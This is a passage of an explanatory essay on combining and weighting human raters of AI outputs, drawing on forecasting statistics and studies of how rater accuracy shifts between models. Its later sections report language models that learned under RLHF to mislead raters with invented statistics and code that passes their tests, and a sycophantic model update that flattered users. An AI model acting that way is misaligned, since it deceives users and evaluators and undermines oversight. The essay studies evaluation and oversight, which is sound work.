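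Picture-quality researchers already weight human raters this way. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) treats a viewer's score as the true quality plus the viewer's constant bias plus random noise that varies in size between viewers. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) applies a similar model to crowdsourced scores. The procedure starts from the plain mean for each question, then estimates each rater's bias and the variance that remains after removing it. It recomputes the means with inverse-variance weights and repeats these steps. The researchers call this "soft rejection" because inconsistent raters get less weight but stay in the data. The method needs no reference answers, but it can only measure severity relative to the panel, so the final scores will be too low if all the raters are severe.

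Weights estimated from only a few items can be badly wrong. On the four reference items in the first section's table, rater B's scores were always exactly two points too low. After correction for severity, B's error variance is zero, compared with 0.25 for A and 3.25 for C, so inverse-variance weighting would give B all the weight. B may well be the best of the three, but four items are too few to show that B never errs. Even with 30 items, the standard error of an estimated variance is about a quarter of the true value.

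### Correlated errors

Raters often make the same mistakes. The *covariance* $c_{rs}$ of two raters is the average product of their errors, and it is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. With $c_{rr} = v_r$, the variance of the weighted average becomes

$$\sum_r \sum_s w_r w_s\, c_{rs}$$

The argument about moving a small amount of weight still works. At the minimum, $\sum_s w_s c_{rs}$ must be the same for every rater $r$, which means that every rater's error has the same covariance with the error of the combined score. If $C$ is the table of covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the solution is

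$$w = \frac{C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Bates and Granger proposed these weights in 1969 for combining pairs of forecasts, and most of the research on them comes from forecasting.

Suppose raters A, B and C are equally good, each with an error variance of 1. A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.8, while C's are independent. The best weights are 0.26 each for A and B and 0.47 for C. When A is too generous, B usually is too, so B's score adds little to A's. Weighting by agreement would instead favor A and B, because they agree with each other more than either agrees with C. The best weights give a variance of 0.47, modestly lower than the simple average's 0.51.

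Strong correlations can also produce negative weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that one of two forecasts gets a negative weight when their correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For two raters with variances of 1 and 4, that limit is 0.5. If their correlation is 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The worse rater makes much the same errors as the better one, only larger, so subtracting part of the worse rater's score cancels some of the better rater's error. The variance falls to 0.8, below the better rater's 1. But if the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.8 and the true correlation is zero, these weights give a variance of 2.2, compared with 1.25 for the simple average. The review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) cites studies from 1992 in which ruling out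 negative weights made regression-based combinations at least as accurate as the simple average.

Weighting cannot remove an error that all raters share. If each has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the average of $k$ raters has a variance of

$$0.4 + \frac{0.6}{k}$$

This is 0.60 for three raters and 0.46 for ten, and it never falls below 0.40. Since the raters are interchangeable, equal weights are best.

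In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) proves that equal weights are optimal whenever the rows of the covariance table have equal sums, even if the correlations differ. For example, if four equally good raters come in two pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, every row adds up to 1.8 and the simple average is optimal.

Elliott also calculated that when all forecasters are equally accurate and no correlation or optimal weight is negative, the simple average's variance is at most 11% above the optimum with three forecasters and 25% with four. Three raters reach the 11% limit if B copies A, because the simple average then gives A's errors two thirds of the weight, while the optimal weight is half. If the least correlated forecasters still have a correlation of 0.4, the largest excess Elliott calculates for three falls below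 5%. Differences in accuracy can matter far more. In the example with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the simple average's variance is 50% above the optimum.

### The cost of estimating the weights

So far the evaluator has known the variances and covariances. In practice they must estimate them from reference items, and estimated weights differ from the best ones. Investors have the same problem when they look for the mix of shares with the least risk. In *Dominating Estimators for the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio*, Frahm and Memmel (2008) give a formula for the cost, which carries over if we read raters for shares and scoring errors for returns. If the errors follow a normal distribution, $k$ raters have all scored the same $m$ reference items, and the evaluator fits the weights to the full covariance table, the expected variance on new items exceeds the optimum by the factor

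$$\frac{m-2}{m-k-1}$$

With five raters and 30 items, the factor is 28/24, so the variance is about 17% higher than with the ideal weights. The excess falls to about 4% with five raters and 100 items, but it is 47% with ten raters and 30 items. It rises with the number of raters because the evaluator must estimate more quantities: 5 variances and 10 covariances for five raters, and 10 variances and 45 covariances for ten. The formula also requires that the items are independent and that no differences in severity remain, since these would add to the error.

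If the five raters are equally good and err independently, the simple average has a variance of 0.20, while the average with fitted weights has an expected variance of 0.23. Equal weights are already optimal in this case, so fitting them only adds variance.

The evaluator won't see this disadvantage on the items used for fitting. Frahm and Memmel's results also imply that, with five equally good raters, the simple average will typically have about 16% *more* variance than the fitted weighted average on those same 30 items. The fitted weights look better there because they partly fit chance variation in that sample. A fair comparison needs items that weren't used for fitting.

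Claeskens and colleagues show where the cost comes from in the case of two forecasts. If the evaluator estimates the weight $w$ on separate items, the combined score has an additional variance of

$$\operatorname{var}(w)\cdot\operatorname{var}(e_1 - e_2)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two errors. An uncertain weight does no harm if the raters always give the same score, and costs more the further apart their scores tend to be. For two independent raters with a variance of 1 each, the second factor is 2. If the estimated weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 0.02 to the simple average's variance of 0.50. A standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.08, or 16%.

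If the evaluator estimates weights from the same scores being combined, the weights can also be correlated with the raters' errors. The combined score can then be biased even if no individual rater is. Methods that estimate the answers and the raters' reliability together, such as the one used for picture quality, carry this risk.

Estimating the weights adds less variance if an evaluator ignores the covariances and uses inverse-variance weights, which require only five estimates for five raters. These weights are more stable, though they are not the best ones if errors are correlated. Claeskens and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with two forecasts and 30 observations, repeated a million times. When the forecasts were equally accurate, weights fitted to the full covariance table gave 3–4% more variance than equal weights, about what the formula above predicts. Weights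 based on the variances alone added little more than 1% at worst. When one forecast was much better than the other, both kinds of fitted weights beat equal weights by up to about 15%, and the variance-only weights kept nearly all of the largest gain.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Forecasters have compared simple and weighted averages for more than fifty years and have repeatedly found that equal weights match or beat weights fitted to past performance. Stock and Watson named this surprising result the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's optimal weights as performing poorly in practice.

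Elliott showed this pattern in forecasts of economic growth since 1980 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. He took 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, fitted weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The simple average had the smaller error in 64% of the groups. Many groups share members, so these are far from 9,015 independent tests, but the result is easy to explain. Some groups had only ten quarters for fitting, and with three forecasters and ten observations, the formula gives a 33% increase in error from estimating the weights. Weighting could also offer only a small gain, since the forecasters were about equally accurate and most pairs had correlations above 0.4.

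Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of estimation error. If the best weights are equal or nearly equal, fitting them can only add noise. Their simulations and their re-analysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies support this explanation, and they recommend ignoring the covariances. They also note that the simple average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example was too small to matter in practice. Claeskens and colleagues explain these findings theoretically. Weights that are optimal when the variances are known may not be optimal once the evaluator has to estimate them, and they are not guaranteed to beat equal weights or even the best single forecast.

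Wang and colleagues report a 2022 analysis by Zischke and others that challenges this explanation. It found that, as the sample grows, estimating the weights adds no bias or variability to the measured performance of the combination. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because the factor $(m-2)/(m-k-1)$ also approaches 1 as $m$ grows. Evaluators with 30 reference items are still far from that limit.

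Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual statistical tests contribute to the puzzle because they can rarely tell two sets of weights apart. In one simulation, the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for fitting and half for testing, a test of whether fitted weights beat equal ones detected the difference less than half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" between a weighted and a simple average is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good.

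Frazier and colleagues also identify a way to avoid the puzzle. Forecasters usually fit each model first and then choose the weights. If they estimate the models and weights together, the combination beats equal weights with enough data, except in trivial cases. Evaluators can't do the same with human raters, whose judgement has no parameters to refit. The closest equivalent would be to train raters to complement one another.

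In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) give the strongest warning against relying on the simple average. They point out that researchers in many published comparisons had carefully selected or built the forecasts beforehand, and that such forecasts may deserve roughly equal weights. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to report that a simple average did badly. In their simulations, adding a poor or redundant forecast could substantially change the simple average's performance.

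Qian and colleagues distinguish between combining forecasts to improve on all of them and combining them to do as well as the best one, whichever that is. The second aim needs much less data. Up to constants, the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasts, while the amount needed to find the best mixture grows almost in proportion to their number. The second aim suits an evaluator who suspects that a panel contains one expert and several near-guessers. If the expert's error variance is 1 and three others have variances of 16, the simple average has a variance of 3.06. Using the expert alone reduces this to 1, and the best mixture only reduces it to 0.84, so finding the expert achieves nearly all of the gain.

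Large amounts of data can also make fitted weights worthwhile. In M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, according to Wang and colleagues. But the method that came second overall learned its weights from 42 features of each series across the whole collection. Evaluators seldom have nearly that many reference items, though a company that evaluates models continuously could pool its records from many tasks.

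### Choosing between them

An evaluator can compare the possible gain with the cost. Let $g$ be the fraction by which the simple average's variance exceeds that of the best weighted average, so that $g = 0.5$ in the example with variances of 1, 1 and 4. Weights fitted to the full covariance table are better on average if

$$m > k + 1 + \frac{k-1}{g}$$

which comes from setting the cost factor equal to $1 + g$. The table shows the number of reference items at which the two methods tie.

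| Raters | $g$ = 5% | $g$ = 10% | $g$ = 25% | $g$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 86 | 46 | 22 | 14 |
| 10 | 191 | 101 | 47 | 29 |

Large differences in rater quality raise $g$ and favour weighting. They are most likely in an unscreened crowd, like the workers in the Ghiasvand study. A panel of trained professionals who have passed the same test probably falls further left in the table, where the simple average is hard to beat. Adding raters also favours the simple average, unless the number of reference items grows too.

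Weighting can help when some raters' errors are more correlated than others'. If two raters out of three tend to make the same errors, the simple average counts those errors twice, so a rater who errs independently should get more weight. If every pair is about equally correlated and the raters are equally good, weighting doesn't improve on the simple average. Covariances are also the hardest part to estimate, so Wang and colleagues advise forecasters with little data to use either the simple average or weights that ignore covariances.

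As a compromise, Elliott suggests trying the simple average of every subset of two or more forecasters and keeping the subset that did best on past data. In the survey data, this method had the largest error of the three in only 12% of the groups, compared with 29% for the simple average of all the forecasters and 59% for fitted weights, though it was also less often the best. Applied to raters, this method screens the panel as a whole and can drop a rater who is accurate but redundant.

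Frahm and Memmel instead mix equal weights with fitted ones. The share of equal weights in the mixture is

$$\kappa = \frac{k-3}{m-k+2}\cdot\frac{1}{\hat g}$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimate of $g$ on the items used for fitting, and the evaluator caps $\kappa$ at 1. For five raters and 30 items, the first fraction is 2/27. If the simple average looks 20% worse than the fitted weights, the final weights are 37% equal and 63% fitted. If it looks only 5% worse, the evaluator uses the simple average. With four or more raters and normally distributed errors, Frahm and Memmel prove that the uncapped mixture has a lower expected variance than the fitted weights alone. It can still lose to the simple average when the raters are equally good.

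All these calculations assume the reference items are a fair sample of what the raters will judge next. Wang and colleagues warn that a structural change, their term for a lasting shift in how the data arise, tends to hurt fitted weights more than the simple average, and Qian and colleagues observed this in simulations. Forecasters sometimes respond by discounting old data. For an evaluator, a new model can be such a change, and collecting more reference items from the old model would only give a more precise estimate of how the raters used to err.

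## How a new model can make old weights wrong

Old weights can be wrong for a new model even if every rater is as skilled and careful as before. A *failure type* is a kind of flaw in a model's outputs, such as a wrong fact or a hidden reasoning error. A rater's *detection rate* for a failure type is the share of those flaws that the rater notices. A rater may be good at spotting one failure type and poor at spotting another, so their usefulness depends on which flaws the model produces.

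### Detection rates and the mix of flaws

Let $f_t$ be the share of the evaluated model's flaws that belong to type $t$, and $d_{rt}$ rater $r$'s detection rate for that type. The rater's overall detection rate is

$$D_r = \sum_t f_t\, d_{rt}$$

The shares $f_t$ describe the model and the rates $d_{rt}$ describe the rater. A test on the old model's outputs usually measures only $D_r$, which mixes the two.

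Suppose three raters look for visible errors, such as a misspelt name, and hidden errors, such as an invalid step in an argument. They are again called A, B and C, but their records are new. Visible errors make up 90% of the old model's errors and 20% of the new model's. This example ignores false alarms for now.

| Rater | Visible errors caught | Hidden errors caught | All flaws, old model | All flaws, new model | Old weight |
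|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.43 | 0.497 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.348 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.155 |

A's rate on the old model, for example, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. Each rater's weight is proportional to their old rate minus one half. On the old model, these weights raise the mean share of flaws flagged from 0.758 under equal weights to 0.804. On the new model, they lower it from 0.583 to 0.526, because A has half the weight and now misses most of the flaws.

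This can happen even if the new model is no worse than the old one in any respect. Suppose the old model made 360 visible and 40 hidden errors in 4,000 outputs, and its developer removed all but 10 of the visible ones. The new model makes 50 errors instead of 400, and none of a new type, but 80% of them are hidden and the order of the raters has reversed.

### How the mix differs between models

Models differ in how they fail. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, then grouped the labels into 17 types. In a separate comparison on one test of knowledge and reasoning, a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's were reasoning errors, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made significantly more factual errors. Both models are now old. The check on the labels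 was fairly easy, because a second language model only had to choose between the assigned label and one random alternative. It chose the assigned label in 92% of cases.

Newer models can differ just as sharply. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same overall score but measured hallucination rates of 15% and 54%. An evaluator who switched from one to the other could need quite different raters.

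In computer code, hidden errors can remain after the visible ones are gone. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) tested language models on writing specifications, which state what a program must do in a form that software can check. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, combined and allowed to repair failed attempts, solved 108 of 110 programs. The researchers compared the specifications for all 110 with expert solutions by hand and still found four that were slightly too strong or too weak. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes a related shift in models that repair their own work. Once they fix the syntax, the code compiles but fails the logical proof.

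Some errors in ordinary prose become rarer because newer models include fewer specific details. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that language models from 2025 avoid names, dates and measures more than models from 2023 did. A rater who built a good record by looking up dates will therefore have fewer to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's answers, reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, many of which a well-informed rater would probably have caught.

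The same change happens more gradually in translation. Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark individual errors, with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. Major errors accounted for 1.73 of the 2.99 points per segment for the weakest English–German machine system, 0.94 of 2.02 for the strongest, and 0.22 of 0.75 for the best human translation. Minor errors therefore make up a larger share of the penalty as translations improve.

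The studies that supported using crowd workers as raters, including Callison-Burch's from 2009, tested older translation systems. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues warned that the studies' findings "may not carry over" to the better systems that followed.

### When the flaws themselves get harder to see

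The formula keeps each rater's detection rate for a failure type fixed, but a new model's hidden errors may be harder to spot than the old model's. Medical researchers call a related problem the *spectrum effect*, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) define in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* as variation between settings in how well a test performs. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a test's detection rate could depend on the disease's severity and its location in the body.

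Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, measured the effect by having the same two experienced pathologists look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach tissue from Portugal and Mozambique, with a DNA test as the reference. The pathologists detected 96.2% of the 104 Portuguese infections but only 66.3% of the 95 Mozambican ones. The researchers suggest that the Mozambican infections were fainter. Among infections that both methods found, 20.6% of those in Mozambique were mild, compared with 5.0% of those in Portugal.

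That explanation is indirect, and the laboratories prepared the DNA samples differently. Still, the difference in detection is large and unlikely to be due to a change in the pathologists. The study reports the two pathologists' results together, so they don't show whether the one who did better in Portugal also did better in Mozambique.

Usher-Smith and colleagues add that a test developed where a disease is common typically catches a smaller share of cases when used where the disease is rare. If the comparison with AI holds, detection rates should fall as models improve.

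### When old weights still help

A fall in detection rates does not by itself make old weights harmful. Write $D'_r$ for rater $r$'s detection rate on the new model, $\bar D'$ for the mean over the $k$ raters, and $w_r$ for the old weights. The gain from using the old weights instead of equal ones is

$$\sum_r w_r D'_r - \bar D' = \sum_r \left(w_r - \frac{1}{k}\right)\left(D'_r - \bar D'\right)$$

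The two sides are equal because the differences $w_r - 1/k$ add up to zero, so subtracting the constant $\bar D'$ from every rate leaves the sum unchanged. The right-hand side is $k$ times the covariance between weights and new detection rates. Old weights therefore raise the mean share of flaws flagged exactly when the two are positively correlated across raters. In the example, the correlation is almost −1.

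The gain can also be split by failure type, since each $D'_r$ is a sum over types. In the example, the old weights raise the mean detection rate by 0.060 for visible errors and lower it by 0.086 for hidden ones, so they beat equal weights as long as visible errors make up more than about 59% of the new model's flaws. They would still beat equal weights if that share fell from 90% to 65%, but the whole order of the raters reverses between 60% and 57%.

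Weights that raise the mean of the weighted vote can also raise its variance. Suppose three raters catch 80%, 79% and 79% of flaws and err independently. Compared with equal weights, giving the first rater 90% of the weight raises the mean of the vote on a flawed output by about half a percentage point and more than doubles the variance.

The mean also doesn't determine the majority verdict. If A, B and C err independently within each failure type, a simple majority of the three catches 62% of the new model's flaws. The weighted majority catches the same ones, because A has slightly less than half the weight and any two raters still outvote the third. But if A caught 96% of visible errors instead of 95%, A's weight would rise to 0.503 and A alone would decide every verdict. The share of flaws caught would then rise from 87% to 89% on the old model, which would look like an improvement, but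 fall from 62% to 43% on the new one.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites earlier findings that a group tends to beat its best member when the members are about equally accurate, and to do worse when they differ a lot. In the simulations in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012), changes that made individuals less accurate also made the group more diverse, and these had opposite effects on the group's accuracy.

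An evaluator who scores raters by overall accuracy might still prefer A if C raises many false alarms. For example, if C wrongly flags 5% of the new model's 3,950 clean outputs, it will raise about 198 false alarms while catching 38 of the 50 flaws.

### Four kinds of change

**All raters get worse but keep their order.** Suppose A, B and C caught 60%, 45% and 30% of hidden errors. Their overall rates would fall from 0.915, 0.765 and 0.57 on the old model to 0.67, 0.52 and 0.36 on the new one. Weights from the old model would still raise the mean rate on the new one, from 0.517 with equal weights to 0.588. They might no longer be the best weights, but they would still favour the better raters.

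**The order changes.** Old weights then do harm if the change is large enough to make the correlation negative, as in the main example. This requires raters with different strengths, and there is some evidence that people notice different flaws. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a developer and domain experts separately coded errors in answers to questions about scholarly work. Of their 49 error codes, 20 overlapped, 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the experts. Some of the difference may reflect what they chose to name rather than what they could see. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) describes a 2010 method that models such differences by finding groups of annotators with different skills and groups of images of different kinds.

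**Raters can start making the same errors.** If no rater can see a flaw, every set of weights gives the same wrong answer. Fluent writing may hide flaws in this way. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can mask factual errors. AI judges can also share a weakness. On grammar questions chosen to be difficult, most of the models in *M-GATE* (2026) scored near chance and tended to accept faulty sentences, although they did well on ordinary questions.

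Sometimes raters miss errors because of how evaluators present the outputs. Läubli and colleagues describe a machine translation that called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency. When professional translators judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the machine's 37.0% of the time and the human's 52.0%. Only four raters took part in each condition, but reweighting the sentence judgements couldn't have made up for the missing context.

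**Mean accuracy falls below one half.** Higher agreement then indicates lower accuracy, so new weights based on agreement can be as bad as the old ones. Consider a panel with four raters like A and one like C. The first four each catch 43% of the new model's flaws and the fifth catches 76%, for an average just under one half. If they err independently within each failure type, each of the four agrees with the rest of the panel on 59% of the flawed outputs, while the fifth, by far the most accurate, agrees on only 42%.

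Most outputs have no flaws, however, so a panel can be right about nearly all outputs while missing most of the flaws. If one output in 80 is flawed, as in the example, the 17-point gap in agreement shrinks to 0.2 points over the whole set. Agreement then depends mainly on how the raters treat clean outputs and barely reflects who catches flaws.

### The rater who notices first

The first rater to notice an unfamiliar flaw will disagree with the other raters. Suppose a rater used to agree with the majority on 80 of every 100 outputs and now flags 10 more in which the majority sees nothing wrong. The rater's agreement falls to 70% whether or not the flags are right, so an evaluator who weights raters by agreement will give this rater less weight even if the flaw is real.

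Neither the Dawid–Skene algorithm nor reference items would help this rater until someone else recognised the flaw. The rater's old record may also be unimpressive, like C's, because judging the old model's outputs rarely required this skill.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement was notably higher for frequent categories of translation error than for rare ones. This suggests that a translator who marks many rare errors will tend to agree less with colleagues. The colleagues may miss rare errors, or the people who mark them may be mistaken more often.

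Evaluators have good reason to distrust lone flags. If A, B and C each wrongly flag 5% of clean outputs, independently of one another, C will be the only one to flag about 178 of the new model's clean outputs and about 11 of its flawed ones, so only 6% of C's lone flags will be right. An evaluator who needs a verdict on a single output should usually side with A and B. But nearly all of the 11 correct flags concern hidden errors, and an evaluator who reads them together may recognise a type of failure that the average conceals.

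In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts that standard evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It then found that the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw the update three days after the launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

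OpenAI faced the same choice between a few uneasy experts and a larger body of favourable evidence, though it was not computing agreement weights. The testers had noticed a change in tone and style but had not identified it as sycophancy, so their warning was easy to discount. Cases like this are also more likely to be published than those where vague worries proved unfounded, which companies have little reason to report.

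### What carries over between models

There is still a serious case for trusting old records. Some raters read the whole answer, look things up and think before they click, while others don't, and these habits have little to do with which model wrote the answer. Ratings from people who click at random, as Liu and colleagues simulated, would be useless for any model.

If the same raters are better at detecting every type of failure, and the weights follow that order, the old weights raise the mean detection rate for each type. No change in the mix of those types can then make the weights lower the overall mean. In the example, the old weights can do harm because A is best at detecting visible errors and worst at detecting hidden ones.

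Even with such specialists, the old weights can beat equal weights if one rater is careless. For example, a fourth rater, D, might catch only 20% of both types of error. D's old rate is below one half, so D gets no weight. On the new model, the four raters' detection rates average 0.488 with equal weights and 0.526 with the old weights, even though the old weights still rank A, B and C in the wrong order. Dropping D and counting the other three equally does better than either, at 0.583, so in this example the old record is useful for excluding D but not for ranking the others.

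Some research on other tasks also suggests that ability carries over. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, choosing people by their screening test scores modestly improved group accuracy on a real-world task. In simulations for *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, groups made up of the people most confident on training questions generally did best on test questions. These groups were less accurate when they were selected using one training question than when they were selected using 5 or 10. However, they were selected by confidence rather than past agreement, and each simulated task used only one kind of question.

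Successive models may also struggle with the same inputs. In the study of program specifications, a statistical model that assumed one shared measure of difficulty predicted success well across 14 combinations of language model and settings. Given a random success and a random failure, it would assign the success a higher probability about 91% of the time. This suggests that a new model's failures won't all be on unfamiliar inputs. But two models may fail on the same hard program in different ways, one with a syntax error that anyone can see and the other with a faulty specification that looks fine.

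The pool of raters therefore partly determines how well general skill protects old weights. In an open crowd, raters may differ more in effort than in specialism. Screening removes some careless raters, so more of the remaining variation may come from who is good at what. Some careless raters may still pass, however. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that annotation quality varied even among crowd workers who had passed a qualification task.

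## Evidence on how raters perform when the model changes

Whether old weights transfer to a new model depends mainly on whether the same raters remain the more accurate ones. Evaluators also need to know whether raters become less accurate on average, because agreement is misleading once most of them are wrong. A third question is whether raters change even when the model stays the same. Researchers have studied all three questions, but rarely together and usually for other reasons.

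### Average accuracy

An early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), found that people judged the outputs of small, now long outdated language models much less accurately after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model learns to produce outputs that score well on a reward model or another automatic measure that stands in for human approval.

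For a reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These raters saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

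| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong outputs detected before | Wrong outputs detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, reward model built on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The training hardly improved the models' correctness, but raters approved more of their outputs.

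The raters were still careful. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the flaws were harder to see. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass them all. One passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. On the reading task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which raters noticed. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer, sometimes with invented statistics.

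Screening did not prevent the fall in accuracy. All the raters had completed a ten-item training round, after which the researchers dropped 10 of 45 candidates for the reading task and 10 of 20 for the programming task.

On the reading task, the error rate rose for 71% of raters under one reward model and 76% under the other. On programs, it rose for 90%. These shares are too large for a few gullible people to explain the result. Wen and colleagues did not report whether the best raters before the training were still the best afterwards, and they may not have had enough data to tell. If each output had one rater, the 35 raters judged about seven outputs each per model. With so few, even if every rater had become worse by the same amount, more than a quarter would have looked no worse by chance.

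In the first condition in the table, mean accuracy fell to 41.5%, below 50%, the point at which agreement stops favouring accurate raters. By the formula for agreement, if one member of a panel of five were 10 points more accurate than another, the more accurate one would agree with the rest 1.3 points less often. This inference assumes that raters err independently and that each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because raters who read the same persuasive argument will often make the same mistake, and these raters seem to have done worse on wrong answers than on right ones.

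A simpler calculation needs neither assumption. A perfect rater agrees with a colleague whenever the colleague is right, which was 41.5% of the time after the training. A rater who approved everything would agree whenever the colleague approved, or roughly 55% of the time if about half of the model's answers were right. Before the training, the figures would have been 57% for the perfect rater and about 48% for the one who approved everything. Fresh agreement weights computed on the trained model's answers would therefore have been higher for the rater who approved everything than for the perfect one.

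In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause of the change. They found that the published code cut the reading passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage. A language model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the reading conditions with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling as reward increased. The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because human judges also work with incomplete information.

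This criticism is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less for the question of how raters perform, because people did judge the later outputs less accurately, however those outputs were produced. But the drop in accuracy may be larger than a typical change from one commercial model to the next would cause. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and no replication by anyone else has turned up.

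A control experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that better models are not always harder to judge. When they rewarded the models for actual correctness, the outputs improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards.

### The order of raters

Checking whether raters' accuracy ranking changes with the model requires results for the same people on several models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports such results for people telling AI-written articles from human-written ones.

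Nine people tried to identify which of 60 articles were written by AI. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Four of the participants did not use language models for writing, and they did little better than chance. The other five, who often used language models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones.

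These five raters then judged four more batches of 60 articles, each again half human-written. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, o1-pro (then a new reasoning model from OpenAI), and o1-pro with instructions to hide the usual signs of AI writing. The researchers based those instructions on the raters' lists of clues, and never told the raters which articles they had misjudged.

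The published hit and false-alarm rates give these numbers of correct verdicts out of 60:

| Rater | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| 2 | 59 | 45 | 53 | 54 | 53 |
| 3 | 54 | 60 | 58 | 35 | 29 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Mean | 56.8 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

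The raters' mean accuracy fell from 95% on the first batch to 83% on the last, and their ranking changed. Rater 2 was the most accurate on GPT-4o and the least accurate on Claude. Rater 3 had a perfect score on Claude but did no better than chance on the disguised articles, and Rater 4 rose from fourth place to first.

Chance explains some of these changes. A rater who is right 95% of the time will usually get between 54 and 60 articles right in a batch, so the differences on GPT-4o mean little. But chance is very unlikely to explain Rater 2's score of 45 on Claude or Rater 3's results on o1-pro.

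The raters' written explanations suggest better reasons. Rater 2 relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, but had never used Claude and did not know which words are typical of it. Inexperience with Claude can't be the only reason, since three other raters had not used it either and each flagged at least 29 of its 30 articles. Rater 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro often used them. Rater 3 mentioned formality in two thirds of the explanations for o1-pro but in none of those for the Claude and paraphrased batches, so this weakness did not show in the earlier record.

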